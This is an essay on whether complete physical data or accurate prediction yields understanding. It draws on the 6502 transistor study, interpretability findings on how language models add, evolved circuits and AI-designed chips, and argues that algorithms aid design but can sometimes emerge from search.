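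Under Woodward's interventionism, each of the 186 transistors is a cause of its game starting, since forcing it on makes the difference between a game and a blank screen. But it is a mistake to infer that the transistor's function is to start that game. Jonas and Kording suggest that the results would have been more meaningful if the processor had repeated a single arithmetic operation. For example, an engineer who had all sixteen sums from the damaged two-bit adder could see that the errors follow a rule and trace them to a false carry. That would be a real discovery about the switch, but the engineer would need the concept of a carry to make it.

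### Rhythms, correlations and a clock

The wiring analysis did somewhat better. Jonas and Kording ran a program that groups transistors by their connections and positions on the part of the chip that contains three of the registers. One group stored data in step with the clock, two mostly inverted signals, and another controlled when the registers read from or wrote to a shared set of wires. These groups correspond to real roles, but they don't show what the registers are for. It would also be wrong to treat them as different kinds of transistor, because the chip has only one physical kind.

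Jonas and Kording treated transistors like neurons by counting each change from off to on as a "spike", the term for a neuron's brief electrical pulse. They then compared each transistor's spiking rate with the brightness of the pixel just displayed. In Space Invaders, a few transistors were strongly "tuned" to particular brightnesses, as some neurons in the visual system seem to be. None of the five they show has a direct role in setting the brightness. Jonas and Kording suspect that both the spiking and the brightness varied with the stage of the game.

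They also looked for correlations among 64 transistors in the first tenth of a second of Space Invaders. Most pairs were almost unrelated, but the group as a whole behaved very differently from 64 independent transistors. Neuroscientists have found the same combination in real neurons and often hope to use it to learn how neurons interact, but on the chip it came from very simple interactions.

When Jonas and Kording averaged the switching over larger regions, they found rhythms that varied between regions and a spread of frequencies much like that in brain recordings. On the chip, this spread is a by-product of running the game, though some researchers take such a spread as a sign that a system is poised between order and disorder.

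They used the same averages to test for Granger causality. One signal "Granger-causes" another if the pasts of both signals predict the second better than the second's past alone. The test correctly indicated that the instruction decoder affects the status flags and that the registers affect the accumulator. But it missed the accumulator's effect on the registers in Pitfall, and in Donkey Kong it wrongly indicated communication between two parts of the decoder that work independently. These errors are unsurprising because the test measures prediction and involves no intervention.

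Finally, Jonas and Kording analyzed all 3,510 transistors at once with a standard dimension-reduction technique, which describes the activity of many units as mixtures of a few underlying patterns. They chose six patterns because six gave the most interpretable results, and compared them with 25 signals whose purpose they knew. Some patterns matched the chip's clock, and another matched the signal that switches between reading from memory and writing to it. Both findings are correct, but a researcher without the list of known signals might not have recognized either, and neither shows that the chip can add.

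### What other methods might have found

When Jonas presented the work at a workshop at MIT in 2015, some neuroscientists said they had had the same idea years before, and others accused him of attacking a straw man, according to Science News' *What Donkey Kong can tell us about how to study the brain* (2016). Terrence Sejnowski of the Salk Institute called the comparison "provocative, but misleading". A processor runs any program on fixed hardware, whereas in a brain "the software is the hardware" and changes whenever the animal learns. Brains also have spare circuits that can take over when others fail, and they evolved, while a small team designed the 6502 to exact specifications.

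These are good reasons not to expect a method to fail on brains just because it failed on a chip. Jonas and Kording reply that most of the differences should make the chip easier to understand. It has far fewer parts, it behaves the same way every time, and an experimenter can change anything in it. Whoever is right about brains, these particular methods did not recover the chip's workings, even with complete data.

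A more relevant criticism is that the study left out some promising methods. In *Can we reverse engineer the brain like a computer?*, Benster imagines applying voltages to a single transistor and observing its response, then testing a handful of transistors the same way to identify the logic gates, and then a circuit such as an adder. Together with the wiring diagram, this might give the description that engineers want. The gates, at least, look easy to find, because in this technology each pull-up marks a gate's output, and one can follow the wires from there.

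Larger circuits would be harder, because someone has to decide which transistors to test together. There are about six trillion ways to choose four of the 3,510. The wiring rules out nearly all of them, but it doesn't show where the adder ends. Jonas and Kording similarly say that better theories would have helped most, since anyone who knew that processors contain adders could have searched for one.

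Jonas and Kording showed that a person can have a perfect simulation of a processor, run thousands of interventions on it, and still not have an explanation. Their experiment doesn't show that the algorithm was missing from the physical data. Shirriff had already traced part of the arithmetic circuit from the photographs, and Jonas and Kording think neuroscientists could understand a processor with different methods.

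### Copying porcelain and copying computers

Guest, Scharfenberg and van Rooij (2025) argue in *Modern Alchemy*, their paper on reverse engineering, that copying a substance is very different from copying a computer.

Their example of a substance is porcelain. Europeans had known of Chinese porcelain for centuries before Johann Böttger, an alchemist in Saxony, produced hard porcelain in 1708. He could check a sample by comparing it with the original. The more properties the two shared, such as whiteness and translucency, the more confident he could be that he had the right recipe.

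Guest and colleagues use the IBM System/360, which went on sale in 1965, as their example of a computer. The Soviet Union and its allies had a working copy by 1971. It ran IBM's programs, but its circuits were often quite different. According to a CIA report that Guest and colleagues quote, one model could line up as many as six instructions in advance and combined features that no single IBM machine offered. Comparing the two machines part by part would have been pointless. The engineers making the copy needed to know what each instruction did, and they learned much of that from IBM documents obtained through licenses and espionage.

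Guest and colleagues conclude that researchers who think of the brain as a computer shouldn't study it as if it were porcelain, by collecting more and more similarities. Two identical laptops can show unrelated images because one person is watching a film and another is programming. A laptop and a single-board computer can show the same film despite having very different hardware. Guest and colleagues count Jonas and Kording among the researchers who mix up the two approaches, and object to the pair's remark that the right structure would be easy to test if someone could think of it.

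The warning about similarities fits the 6502 results well. The chip's rhythms and correlations resemble a brain's, although the two have little else in common. But the objection to looking for structure goes too far, because only structure distinguishes the column adder from the lookup adder.

Guest and colleagues also point out that no general procedure can determine whether two computers do the same thing. Like Turing's result on the halting problem, this assumes unlimited memory. The 6502's adder takes two bytes and a carry flag, so in binary mode it has 2¹⁷, or 131,072, possible inputs, which a modern computer could check in a fraction of a second. A whole computer has far too many possible states to check, so anyone copying one needs another source of information.

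Knowledge of what a chip's parts do usually comes from its designers. Guest and colleagues quote an engineer, Michael Rekoff, who thought in 1985 that starting from a clean sheet of paper would probably be easier than reproducing a microprocessor from specimens. Visual6502 later showed that the wiring of at least a small chip can be recovered from specimens. But Jonas and Kording wrote in their preprint that they knew the chip's modules were meaningful because "the designers told us so". The published version omits this reason, which was incomplete because an engineer can also test what a part does, for example by holding the carry wire high and seeing whether the next column changes.

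### One causal question becomes twenty-three

Experimenters can often establish that one thing causes another without knowing how. Someone who changes the adder's inputs and watches the output soon learns that the inputs determine it. To explain the mechanism, experimenters have to establish several causal claims instead of one. If X affects Z through Y, they have to show that X affects Y and that Y affects Z.

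The two-bit adder has 23 switches, and to describe each one is to make a causal claim, that a high voltage on one wire helps to pull down another. We can explain each claim by the movement of charge carriers through silicon, but that explanation makes more causal claims. At some point we have to accept a claim because experiments support it, without having a further mechanism.

A correct account of one part of the mechanism can also mislead. A high signal on wire a0 tends to raise the units digit s0 through r0 and to lower it through n0 and c1. The net effect is to raise s0 when b0 is low and lower it when b0 is high. A researcher who had studied only the route through r0 would be wrong about half of the cases, while one who knew only that the circuit adds would get them all right.

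This explains why a complete list of low-level causes can leave someone with more questions than before, but it isn't an argument against looking for mechanisms.

### When better predictions bring less understanding

Chirimuuta (2018), in *Prediction versus Understanding in Computationally Enhanced Neuroscience*, argues that neuroscientists increasingly face a trade-off between predicting a system well and understanding it. Chirimuuta takes the standard for understanding from the philosopher Henk de Regt, who holds that a theory is intelligible to scientists if they can recognize its characteristic consequences without doing the exact calculation. An oracle like Deutsch's would not meet this standard.

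Chirimuuta's main example is software that moves a robotic arm or a cursor using signals from the brain's motor cortex. A method from 1986 assumes that each neuron has a preferred direction of movement and fires according to the cosine of the angle between that direction and the intended one. For each neuron, the software draws an arrow in the preferred direction, with its length set by the change in the neuron's firing, and then adds the arrows together.

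If four neurons prefer right, up, left and down, and the intended movement is at 45 degrees, the changes are in the proportion 1, 1, −1 and −1. The arrows add up to 2 to the right and 2 upward, which gives the intended 45 degrees. Adding a second neuron that prefers right makes the total 3 to the right and 2 upward, or about 34 degrees. The method therefore also assumes that the preferred directions are evenly spread.

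Researchers now think both assumptions are false. The method still worked surprisingly well for almost three decades, partly because the brain compensated for the errors while the person was using the device. In 2006, researchers made movement predictions more accurate by combining the neural signals with an expectation of how the movement would continue. Artificial neural networks now predict much better than models that people write by hand, but even the experts who build them often can't follow how they produce a particular prediction.

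The transistor simulator isn't intelligible by de Regt's criterion either, because nobody can look at 3,510 switches and see what Donkey Kong will do next without running the simulation. But Chirimuuta's trade-off between prediction and intelligibility doesn't hold for the chip in general. People can predict the digits just as well from a gate diagram or a program listing as from the transistors, and they can reason about the diagram or listing without simulating every step. Engineers get both prediction and intelligibility because they built the chip to have closed levels. The trade-off may be most severe in systems where nobody has found such a level, and the motor cortex could be one of them.

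De Regt also holds that intelligibility depends on the scientists' skills, so a mind that could take in all 3,510 switches at once might find the simulator perfectly intelligible.

### Adding on circles

Researchers have the same complete access to an artificial neural network as to a simulated chip, but no designer can explain the network's parts. Llama-3.1-8B is a language model, a network that predicts the next word of a text, and it has about eight billion numbers called weights. Anyone who has the weights can calculate the model's output exactly for any prompt. The weights came from training on text, and nobody wrote a procedure for addition into them.

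Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, found that the model uses ordinary addition to answer questions such as "what month is six months after August?" August is month 8, so the model adds 6 and 8 to get 14, and later layers of the network convert 14 to February. Researchers had already found that language models represent the months as points around a circle, so a natural guess had been that the model starts at August and moves six twelfths of the way around.

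The addition also uses circles, but these represent numbers rather than months. Earlier work had found that language models represent a number by its positions on several circles, with periods such as 2, 5, 10 and 100. On the circle with period 10, each step of 1 is a turn of 36 degrees. The procedure adds numbers by adding their angles.

| Circle | Angle for 6 | Angle for 8 | Total | Position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
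| Period 2 | 1,080° | 1,440° | 2,520°, same as 0° | even |
| Period 5 | 432° | 576° | 1,008°, same as 288° | 4, 9, 14, 19, … |
| Period 10 | 216° | 288° | 504°, same as 144° | 4, 14, 24, … |
| Period 100 | 21.6° | 28.8° | 50.4° | 14 |

The last circle would be enough for sums below 100 if it were perfectly precise. But neighboring numbers are only 3.6 degrees apart on it, so a small error would turn 14 into 13 or 15. The shorter circles separate neighboring numbers much more clearly. Kantamneni and Tegmark found this procedure in three language models and suspect that the models use it for accuracy, much as people work with decimal digits instead of slide rules (*Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, 2025).

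### Moving 14 from one question to another

To test their account, Feucht and colleagues intervened on the model's internal state, the list of numbers that each layer passes to the next. They searched for the part of this state that represents a particular quantity, copied it from one prompt's state into another's, and checked whether the answer changed as it would if the model followed the procedure. Causal abstraction requires this kind of matching intervention.

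Before a certain step in layer 18, Feucht and colleagues could replace the starting month or the number of months separately, with over 95% accuracy. After that step, replacing the starting month worked far less often, but replacing the answer worked almost perfectly, so the model evidently combines the two numbers at that step. They traced the addition to 28 neurons, about 0.2% of those in that part of the layer. These neurons form clusters that each handle one of the circles.

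They then moved sums between different kinds of question. When they copied the result of "6 + 8 =" into a question about months, the procedure predicted "February". When they copied the result of "six months after August" into an unrelated addition, it predicted 14. The second test also checks whether the model had already converted the sum into a month. If it had, sums of 3 and 15 would have produced the same number, because both stand for March. These sums produced different numbers, and the model never answered the addition with the name of a month.

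The model therefore has a circle of months but doesn't use it to add, as one would naturally guess. Feucht and colleagues found the circle at the position where the prompt names the month, but at the position where the model adds, it appears only several layers after the addition. Like the tuned transistors in Space Invaders, the circle is a pattern in the data that someone could easily mistake for part of the computation.

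The procedure also explains some of the model's mistakes. Llama often gets questions such as "twenty months after October" wrong, and someone who only ran its eight billion weights would see just the wrong month. When Feucht and colleagues copied its internal result into an addition problem, they found that it had reached the correct sum, 30, in 63% of such tests. It could add 20 and 10 but often failed to convert 30 into June.

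### What the procedure leaves unexplained

These tests didn't always succeed. Copying sums into questions about months, weekdays and hours produced the predicted answer at least 40% of the time. For months, this was about as often as the model answers correctly without any intervention. Copying in the other direction worked in just over 60% of cases, including some where the model answered 114 instead of 14. Feucht and colleagues suggest that months never require a hundreds digit, so the model leaves it unspecified. They could also change the answer by turning the circles directly, but only when they made the signal ten times as strong as normal, so something else in the model may also influence the answer.

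Some tests may have failed because the researchers copied slightly too much or too little of the internal state, so we can't conclude that the procedure explains 40% or 60% of the model's arithmetic. Kantamneni and Tegmark measured this more directly in GPT-J, a model with six billion weights. They replaced the signals entering its most important neurons with values calculated from their formula for the circles, and fixed all the other neurons at their average. The model then performed about 75% as well as it did with the real signals in the same neurons.

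Kantamneni and Tegmark also couldn't isolate the step that forms the sum. They suspect that the model uses identities such as

cos(a + b) = cos a cos b − sin a sin b,

but they didn't find this calculation in GPT-J. So they had every weight, a procedure that passed many tests, and a gap at the central step.

A different account of how language models do arithmetic has also passed intervention tests. *Modular Arithmetic* (2025) describes separate circuits for the units, tens and hundreds, so swapping the neurons for one digit between two sums should change only that digit in the answer. This account could be compatible with the circles, since a circle with period 10 represents the units digit. Different models may also add in different ways, as the column adder and the lookup adder do.

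The philosophical paper *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) treats the addition circuit in Llama as a reason to expect correct answers to sums the model has never seen, as long as the circuit continues to control the output. That condition doesn't always hold. In tests on 13 models, *Shared circuits predict whether LLMs generalize across formats in arithmetic reasoning* (2026) found that the number-processing circuit had the strongest effect on the questions the models answered correctly. Some of the behavior that a recovered procedure doesn't explain may therefore come from cases where the model has the procedure but hardly uses it.

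## Does designing a new machine require the algorithm?

The 6502 and the language models already existed when researchers set out to understand them. A designer has no device to study yet. Deutsch's story of the oracle and the spaceship suggests that predictions alone would be of little help here, and the argument behind it has four premises:

1. A predictor can only work out what a given arrangement of parts will do.
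2. A designer starts from the behavior the customer wants and has to find an arrangement that produces it.
3. There are far too many possible arrangements to try them all.
4. An algorithmic explanation splits the task into parts that designers can solve separately.

The conclusion is that only explanation makes design possible, and that for a computer this means understanding the algorithm.

Engineers know the difference between the first two premises. *Efficient Automatic Design of a 2D TMD FET*, a paper on extremely thin transistors, describes a model that quickly predicts a transistor's performance from its dimensions. Finding dimensions that give a required performance is harder, partly because several sets of dimensions may give the same performance.

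### Too many wirings to try

The third premise is true even of the two-bit adder. Suppose someone knows that the circuit needs 23 switches and 13 pull-ups, but not how to connect the switches. Each switch has three terminals, and each terminal could go to any of 22 points: the seventeen wires, ground, and the four junctions between switches in series. That gives 22⁶⁹, or about 4 × 10⁹², wirings. Many of these are the same circuit with its parts swapped, but at least 10⁵⁵ are different circuits. A predictor that tested 10¹⁸ of them per second would need 10³⁷ seconds, far longer than the age of the universe, which is about 4 × 10¹⁷ seconds.

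Dividing the circuit into gates makes the search easy. Each gate in the adder has at most two switches, so it has at most six terminals to connect. Each terminal can go to one of at most five points (the two inputs, the output, ground and one junction). That gives at most 5⁶, or 15,625, wirings per gate, and about 203,000 for all thirteen gates. A predictor could test that many quickly. But someone has to know which thirteen gates the circuit needs, and the designer of this adder got them from column addition.

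### Two watchmakers

The economist and computer scientist Herbert Simon gave the best-known illustration of why it helps to divide a task. In *The architecture of complexity* (1962), two watchmakers, Tempus and Hora, make watches with 1,000 parts each. They often have to answer the telephone, and each time the unfinished assembly falls apart. Tempus builds each watch in one go. Hora puts together stable groups of ten parts, joins ten of these into a larger group, and then joins ten larger groups into a watch. This takes 111 assemblies of ten pieces each, but Hora loses only the one in progress when he is interrupted.

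Jerome Saltzer's *Suggestions for classroom discussion* (1996), written for a computer engineering course at MIT, works out how much this helps. If p is the chance of an interruption at each step, adding one part takes T = 1/(1 − p) tries on average. The watchmaker has to assemble all the earlier parts before each try, so the average number of steps for k parts is

Sₖ = T + T·Sₖ₋₁ = T + T² + … + Tᵏ.

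With a 1% chance of interruption, Tempus needs about 2,316,257 steps per watch. Hora needs about 10.6 steps per assembly and 1,174 per watch, so Hora makes 1,973 times as many watches. Simon put this ratio at about 4,000. Saltzer credits the computer scientist Nancy Lynch with noticing the error, and says Simon counted the work lost per interruption when he needed the work lost per assembly.

The parable supports less of the design argument than it seems to, because it is about assembling watches, and Hora can do that without understanding how a watch keeps time. Stable subassemblies would help a blind process as much as an intelligent one. Saltzer also stresses that Simon's thesis was about which complex systems survive, not advice to designers to start with a hierarchy.

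In design, the counterpart of a stable subassembly is a part that someone can finish and test before the rest exists. One column of an adder is such a part, because column addition specifies which digit and carry it should produce. A designer who knew only what the whole adder should output could use a predictor to find out what a half-built adder would do, but not whether that was right.

Dividing a machine this way also requires its parts to affect one another only in ways the designer allowed for. Simon thought that most complex systems are "nearly decomposable" in this sense. Paul Cilliers, introducing a reprint of Simon's paper, considers this a little optimistic, since connections that cut across the hierarchy can have effects that are hard to predict. That is a fair worry about brains and economies, but chips are different because their designers work to make them nearly decomposable.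 The blog post *What is reductionism* notes that modular design deliberately minimizes interactions that are not in the specification.

### Eight cases instead of 2¹²⁸

Designers also have to know that a design works before they pay for a factory to make it. A 64-bit adder takes two 64-bit numbers, so there are 2¹²⁸, or about 3.4 × 10³⁸, possible pairs of inputs. Testing them all at 10¹⁸ pairs per second would take almost 11 trillion years.

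Random tests are no substitute. Suppose the adder fails only when a carry starts in the lowest column and travels through all the others. Both lowest digits must then be 1, which happens in a quarter of random pairs, and each of the other 63 columns must contain exactly one 1, which has a probability of one half per column. A random pair therefore triggers the fault with probability 2⁻⁶⁵, so a billion random tests per second would find it about once every 1,200 years.

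If the adder works column by column, a short proof covers every pair of numbers. Each column takes a digit a from one number, a digit b from the other, and a carry c from the column below, so there are only eight possible combinations of inputs.

| How many of a, b and c are 1 | Combinations | Carry out | Digit of the sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| One | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Two | 3 | 1 | 0 |
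| Three | 1 | 1 | 1 |

For all eight combinations of the bits a, b and c, a + b + c equals the sum digit plus twice the carry out. An engineer can quickly check this for one column.

The rest follows by induction, a method of proof that shows that if a claim is true at one stage, it is true at the next. Let Aₙ and Bₙ be the numbers that the lowest n digits of each input represent, let Sₙ be the number that the lowest n digits of the output represent, and let cₙ be the carry out of those n columns. The claim is that

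Aₙ + Bₙ = Sₙ + 2ⁿcₙ.

Before the first column, everything is 0, so the claim is true. If it is true for n columns, the next column adds 2ⁿ(a + b) to the left side. Adding the same amount to the right side combines with the old carry to give 2ⁿ(a + b + c). By the eight cases, that equals 2ⁿ times the new digit plus 2ⁿ⁺¹ times the new carry, so the claim is true for n + 1 columns. After 64 steps, it is true for the whole adder.

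The proof depends on the algorithm because it uses the carry to connect each column to the next, so it doesn't apply to an adder that looks up its answers. It also assumes that every gate follows its truth table, which is true only if the voltages stay within their margins and no part is faulty. Designers still need physics to show that the gates work, but only for a few kinds of gate rather than for 2¹²⁸ sums.

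### Chips without device physics

Designers can leave even that physics to someone else. Carver Mead and Lynn Conway showed how in their textbook *Introduction to VLSI Systems* (1980), which taught computer scientists to lay out chips themselves. Earlier rules for drawing a chip were often long and differed from one manufacturing process to the next. Mead and Conway wrote a short set of rules that gave dimensions as multiples of a single length, λ, which depends on how accurately a factory can place the edges of its patterns.

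For example, metal lines have to be at least 3λ wide and 3λ apart, and lines of polysilicon, the material of the control terminals, at least 2λ wide. A transistor forms wherever a polysilicon line crosses a strip of conducting silicon, and the designer can treat it as a switch. When a factory improves its process, λ gets smaller, and in principle the same drawing still works. Physicists and process engineers do their calculations and measurements once, and everyone who follows the rules benefits. The rules waste some silicon because they have to be safe for every layout, which makes them more cautious than many layouts need.

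The same separation exists at higher levels. In the pocket calculator example from *What is reductionism*, the adder might pass its carries from column to column or use extra gates to compute them sooner. As long as it adds correctly and on time, only the adder's designer needs to know which method it uses. The designer, in turn, doesn't need to know how the gates work inside. Today both adders and gates come from libraries of tested designs.

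But good designers sometimes look below the level they are working at. The same post describes a circuit that sends a signal to one input of an XOR gate directly and to the other through two inverters. An XOR gate outputs 1 only if its inputs differ. Two inverters cancel out, so according to the truth tables the circuit always outputs 0. But the inverters take time to respond, so whenever the signal changes, the gate's inputs differ for a moment and it emits a short pulse. Engineers use this circuit to detect changes, and they could not have designed it from truth tables alone.

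### Stories about causes, and a program that plays chess

In *Cause and Effect* (2014), the computer scientist Daniel Hillis writes that models of causation let us design factories and computers with "fabulously long chains of causes and effects". This works because engineers make parts that suit such models. For example, a logic gate's inputs affect its output, but not the reverse.

Yet Hillis also thinks that causes don't exist in nature and are only convenient stories. Newton's equation F = ma, for example, doesn't imply that force causes acceleration any more than that mass causes force. We say that force causes acceleration because we can usually choose the force and not the mass. This may be true of the equation, but it is hard to extend to the gates. Grounding a gate's input may change its output, but grounding its output leaves its inputs unchanged. That difference doesn't depend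 on the stories we tell, and an adder whose gates lacked it wouldn't work.

In *Angry Atoms*, Yudkowsky treats being able to build something as evidence of understanding it. He imagines a hunter-gatherer who hears that people are made of atoms, pictures billiard balls, and can't see how they could be angry or carry out a plan. Telling him that neurons process information leaves the crucial step unexplained. But a programmer who knows how to make a chess program out of ordinary matter has taken "a genuine step" across the gap between matter and mind.

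The programmer knows an algorithm called minimax. The program scores the position that would follow each of its moves and each possible reply. It rates each move by its lowest score, as if the opponent would choose the reply that is worst for the program, and plays the move with the highest rating. If one move leads to a score of 5 or −2, depending on the reply, and another leads to 1 or 2, the program chooses the second, because that guarantees at least 1. Someone who knows this algorithm can see how a machine without desires can plan, and can build such a machine from any suitable parts.

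Yudkowsky admits that even this programmer can't picture how the transistors produce the chess play, because there are too many transistors and too many moves. The programmer can still build the machine, so a designer evidently doesn't need to follow the whole connection between levels. This is good evidence that knowing an algorithm can be enough for design. It doesn't show that the algorithm is necessary, because people can also build things that nobody understands.

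### A circuit without a designer

Biological evolution produced eyes and brains by variation and selection, without anyone understanding them. But it needed an enormous number of trials over billions of years, and nobody could have chosen in advance which organs it would produce.

Engineers can use artificial evolution to get a particular result. Adrian Thompson's *An evolved circuit, intrinsic in silicon, entwined with physics* (1996) describes an experiment on a field-programmable gate array, a chip that users can rewire by writing bits to its memory. The goal was a circuit that would output a steady 5 V for one of two tones, 1 kHz and 10 kHz, and 0 V for the other. This would be easy with a clock to time the waves, but the circuit had none, and many people thought the task was impossible. The circuit's cells respond within a few nanoseconds, while one wave of the lower tone lasts a million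 nanoseconds.

A string of 1,800 bits set the functions and connections of 100 cells on a chip. A program began with fifty random strings, loaded each into the chip, played ten bursts of sound and scored the string. The best string passed unchanged into the next generation. The program made the other 49 by combining strings, choosing high-scoring ones more often, and flipping an average of 2.7 bits in each.

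| Generation | What the best circuit did |
|---|---|
| 0 | output 5 V whatever the tone |
| 220 | mostly copied its input to its output |
| 650 | stayed high for 1 kHz, with some drops, and still copied 10 kHz |
| 2,800 | told the tones apart, with rapid glitches during 10 kHz |
| 4,100 | worked perfectly |

There are 2¹⁸⁰⁰, or about 7 × 10⁵⁴¹, such strings. The program ran for 5,000 generations and tested about 250,000 of them, at five seconds each, in two to three weeks while Thompson worked on another project. Although nobody can try every arrangement, the design argument goes wrong because that isn't necessary if a partly successful arrangement scores better than a useless one and small changes can improve it.

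The scoring took some insight. In earlier experiments, Thompson had scored only whether the output was above or below the threshold for a digital 1, and those experiments failed. The successful version compared the average output voltage for the two tones, so even a small difference raised the score. Thompson also had to calibrate the scoring so that a wire leading straight from input to output would score zero. All this required knowing how to guide a search, but not how a circuit might tell two tones apart.

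The final circuit used only 32 cells. Some had no connected path to the output, but the circuit worked less well when Thompson held them at constant values. They probably affected their neighbors through the power supply or electromagnetic fields. In the paper's words, the gates were "not being used to 'do' logic", and the voltages often made no sense as digits while the circuit was evolving. Later analysis explained most of how the circuit turns its first response into a steady output, but not how it registers the length of a wave.

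According to Thompson, people couldn't have designed this circuit on paper, because they would have had to consider equations for every piece of metal, oxide and silicon at once. Human designers therefore divide a system into parts, restrict how the parts interact, and do the same within each part. Evolution doesn't need these restrictions, so it could exploit effects that a designer would have suppressed.

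This freedom made the circuit less reliable than buyers expect a chip to be. Its score fell by about 7% when Thompson moved it to another region of the same chip. Another member of the final population came within 0.1% of a perfect score there, and 100 more generations of evolution restored perfect performance. The circuit worked over the 10 °C range in which it had evolved, but its output was no longer steady for both tones when Thompson warmed it to 43 °C with a light bulb or cooled it to 23.5 °C by opening the laboratory windows.

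Salon's *When machines breed* (2004) reports that evolved designs have sometimes matched already patented inventions, and that others were hard to analyze afterward. Elektor's *Circuit Shorts* reports that evolving hardware still had no mainstream use by 2021. Conventional methods already produced digital circuits that worked on every copy of a chip, so there was little demand for evolved circuits that might not.

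### Radio chips that look like QR codes

Search has done much better in radio engineering. Radio chips contain metal structures such as filters, which let some frequencies through and block others. Engineers usually start from a known template and adjust it through many rounds of simulation. A team at Princeton University and IIT Madras instead trained neural networks to predict a structure's electromagnetic behavior from its shape, then used the predictions to find shapes with the behavior they wanted. ZME Science reports that this method took minutes to produce filters that would otherwise have taken days or weeks.

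An antenna designed without a template can take a vast number of shapes. In *Deep Learning Aided Modelling and Inverse Design for Multi-Port Antennas*, Karahan, Shao and Sengupta divide a surface into small elements that together can form almost any antenna. Even a grid of 16 by 16 squares, each either metal or bare, would have 2²⁵⁶ (about 10⁷⁷) possible patterns.

Kaushik Sengupta, who leads the Princeton group, said of the results, "Humans cannot really understand them, but they can work better" (Electronics Online, *Researchers leverage AI for wireless chip design*). He compared one amplifier's layout to a QR code in a 2026 article discussed in Boing Boing's *AI-designed radio chips look like QR codes and beat human ones*. Electronics For You reports more cautiously that the group's layouts matched those of experienced engineers and sometimes outperformed them. ZME Science quotes Sengupta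 as saying that human designers still have to correct pitfalls.

Chips like these can even be designed without neural networks. USC Viterbi's *This Algorithmic Framework Is Discovering Novel Chip Designs Never Invented Before* (2026) describes how a researcher, Chenna, designs them using only prediction by physical simulation and a guided random search, with no earlier examples. The chips use several layers of metal, while earlier work of this kind used one.

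The radio chips are a clear counterexample to the claim that design requires an explanation. Their makers can use the laws of electromagnetism to predict what each shape will do, but they have no short account of why it works. But a processor is a better test of whether design requires the algorithm, because a filter doesn't carry out steps on data and so has no algorithm.

### A processor from examples

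In *Pushing the Limits of Machine Design* (2023), Cheng, Jin and colleagues describe a processor that a program generated from examples of inputs and their correct outputs. The program first guesses that an output digit is always 0 or always 1. If random examples contradict the guess, it picks one input digit and guesses separately for when that digit is 0 and when it is 1. It repeats this step for each guess that fails, and merges any cases that agree on a large sample of examples.

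Cheng and colleagues illustrate this with an eight-bit adder. For the fifth digit of the sum, the program splits the examples into four cases according to the fifth digits of the two inputs. It finds that 0 and 0 can be merged with 1 and 1, and that 0 and 1 can be merged with 1 and 0. These merges work because, in column addition, the digit of the sum equals the carry from the lower columns if the two input digits are equal, and is the opposite of the carry if they differ. The program then has only to work out the carry, a concept that nobody gave it. The finished diagram has 139 nodes, compared with about 65,536 if the program had split the cases in a random order and merged nothing.

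The processor had 1,798 input bits and 1,826 output bits. The number of possible truth tables of that size has more than 10⁵⁴⁰ digits. The program designed the processor in less than five hours on 68 servers, while a human team had spent about 5,000 hours on an equivalent design. The manufactured chip runs Linux and performs about as well as Intel's 80486SX from 1991.

This is impressive evidence against the view that search works only for small circuits. But Cheng and colleagues took their examples from existing test programs, and from random inputs whose outputs they could get from a simulator or from another processor with the same instructions. People had already specified what each instruction does and built machines that do it. The program found a new circuit for an existing specification, which is closer to copying IBM's computer, as the Soviets did, than to inventing one.

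Cheng and colleagues also report that the program discovered the von Neumann architecture, the standard division of a processor into a control unit and an arithmetic unit. They could recognize both units in the result. However, a large part of the architecture was given in advance, because the inputs and outputs already included the instruction, the registers and the program counter, which keeps track of the next instruction.

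The program can also miss rare errors, because it compared cases on at most a million examples each. If two cases differ on one input in ten million, there is a 90% chance that a million random examples will miss the difference. Adding examples from failed tests helps, and so do test programs that experienced engineers wrote for difficult cases. An engineer who knows about carries can deliberately test a carry that travels through all 64 columns, rather than wait 1,200 years for one to occur by chance.

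The next version brought in more human knowledge. In the first processor, each instruction had to finish before the next could start. *QiMeng-CPU-v2* (Cheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a processor that runs several instructions at once and is about 380 times faster, comparable to ARM's Cortex-A53. When instructions overlap, one may need a result that an earlier one hasn't produced yet. Human designers add circuits that predict the missing value.

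People used their understanding of how processors work to decide that there should be such a predictor. They divided it into three parts, for memory, the program counter and the registers, as human designers do, and the program learned the details by search. The predictor makes a prediction only when that prediction is certain to be correct, because a wrong one would make the processor give wrong results, while a missing one only slows it down.

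### The level at which AI tools work

Language models that help design digital chips work at the same levels of description as human engineers. *VSpector* (2026), which presents a method for finding bugs in processors from their specifications, cites one model that writes Verilog and a group of models that turn specifications into assertions. Verilog is a language for describing registers and what happens to their contents, and other software translates the description into gates. An assertion is a condition that the signals must always satisfy. For example, after an addition, the result register must hold the sum of the other two registers.

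So AI designs radio chips as patterns of metal and digital chips largely as operations on data. The models learned Verilog from code that people wrote, so their use of it is weak evidence that every designer would need it. A better reason is that a digital chip has closed levels, and a tool that works at a closed level can ignore everything below it. In a radio structure, the field from each piece of metal affects the others, so there may be no such level, and a search through shapes loses less by not using one.

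### A bridge with a different span

A defender of the design argument can reply that a search has to start again whenever the specification changes. The forum post *The real difference between Reductionism and Emergentism* develops this reply as a dialogue about building a brick bridge. The reductionist, R, uses a powerful computer to generate random arrangements of bricks and calculate the forces on each brick until it finds a bridge that stands up. The emergentist, E, thinks R needs to know about arches, and objects that R has learned nothing that would help with a bridge of a different span and can only repeat the whole process.

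R answers that the computer could solve many cases and use pattern recognition to find rules that also apply to new spans. E asks for more general principles to explain those rules. R says that the program can propose and test hypotheses as well as any person could. The post concludes that who has won is a matter of convention. R has reached an explanation by starting from bricks, and E can point out that the rules R found are about arches.

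Adders illustrate E's objection. Someone who found a two-bit adder by trying out wirings would have to search a much larger space for a three-bit one, whereas someone who understood the carry would add another column and could extend the adder to 64 columns with the same proof. Engineers who use search have this problem in practice. *Advancing statistical learning and artificial intelligence in nanophotonics inverse design* notes that knowledge gained in one search typically doesn't carry over to the next.

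But the objection applies to bare search, and engineers now have an intermediate option. A neural network that has learned how shape affects behavior can help with many targets. *Artificial Intelligence-Driven Metasurfaces Spanning Multidimensional Light Field Control and Free Space Computing* contrasts older methods, which start from scratch for each new target, with trained networks that adjust a design within milliseconds. Engineers can use such a network without being able to state its rules. However, because it learned those rules from a limited range of examples, it gives less assurance about a very different target than the proof gives about a 64-bit adder.

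In the last two answers, R concedes more than it seems, because a program that extracts rules from its solutions and finds the principles behind them has produced an explanation, no matter who reads it. With the eight-bit adder, the program began to do this when it merged cases that behaved alike, which led it to the carry. A designer therefore doesn't need to start with the algorithm and may get it from a search.

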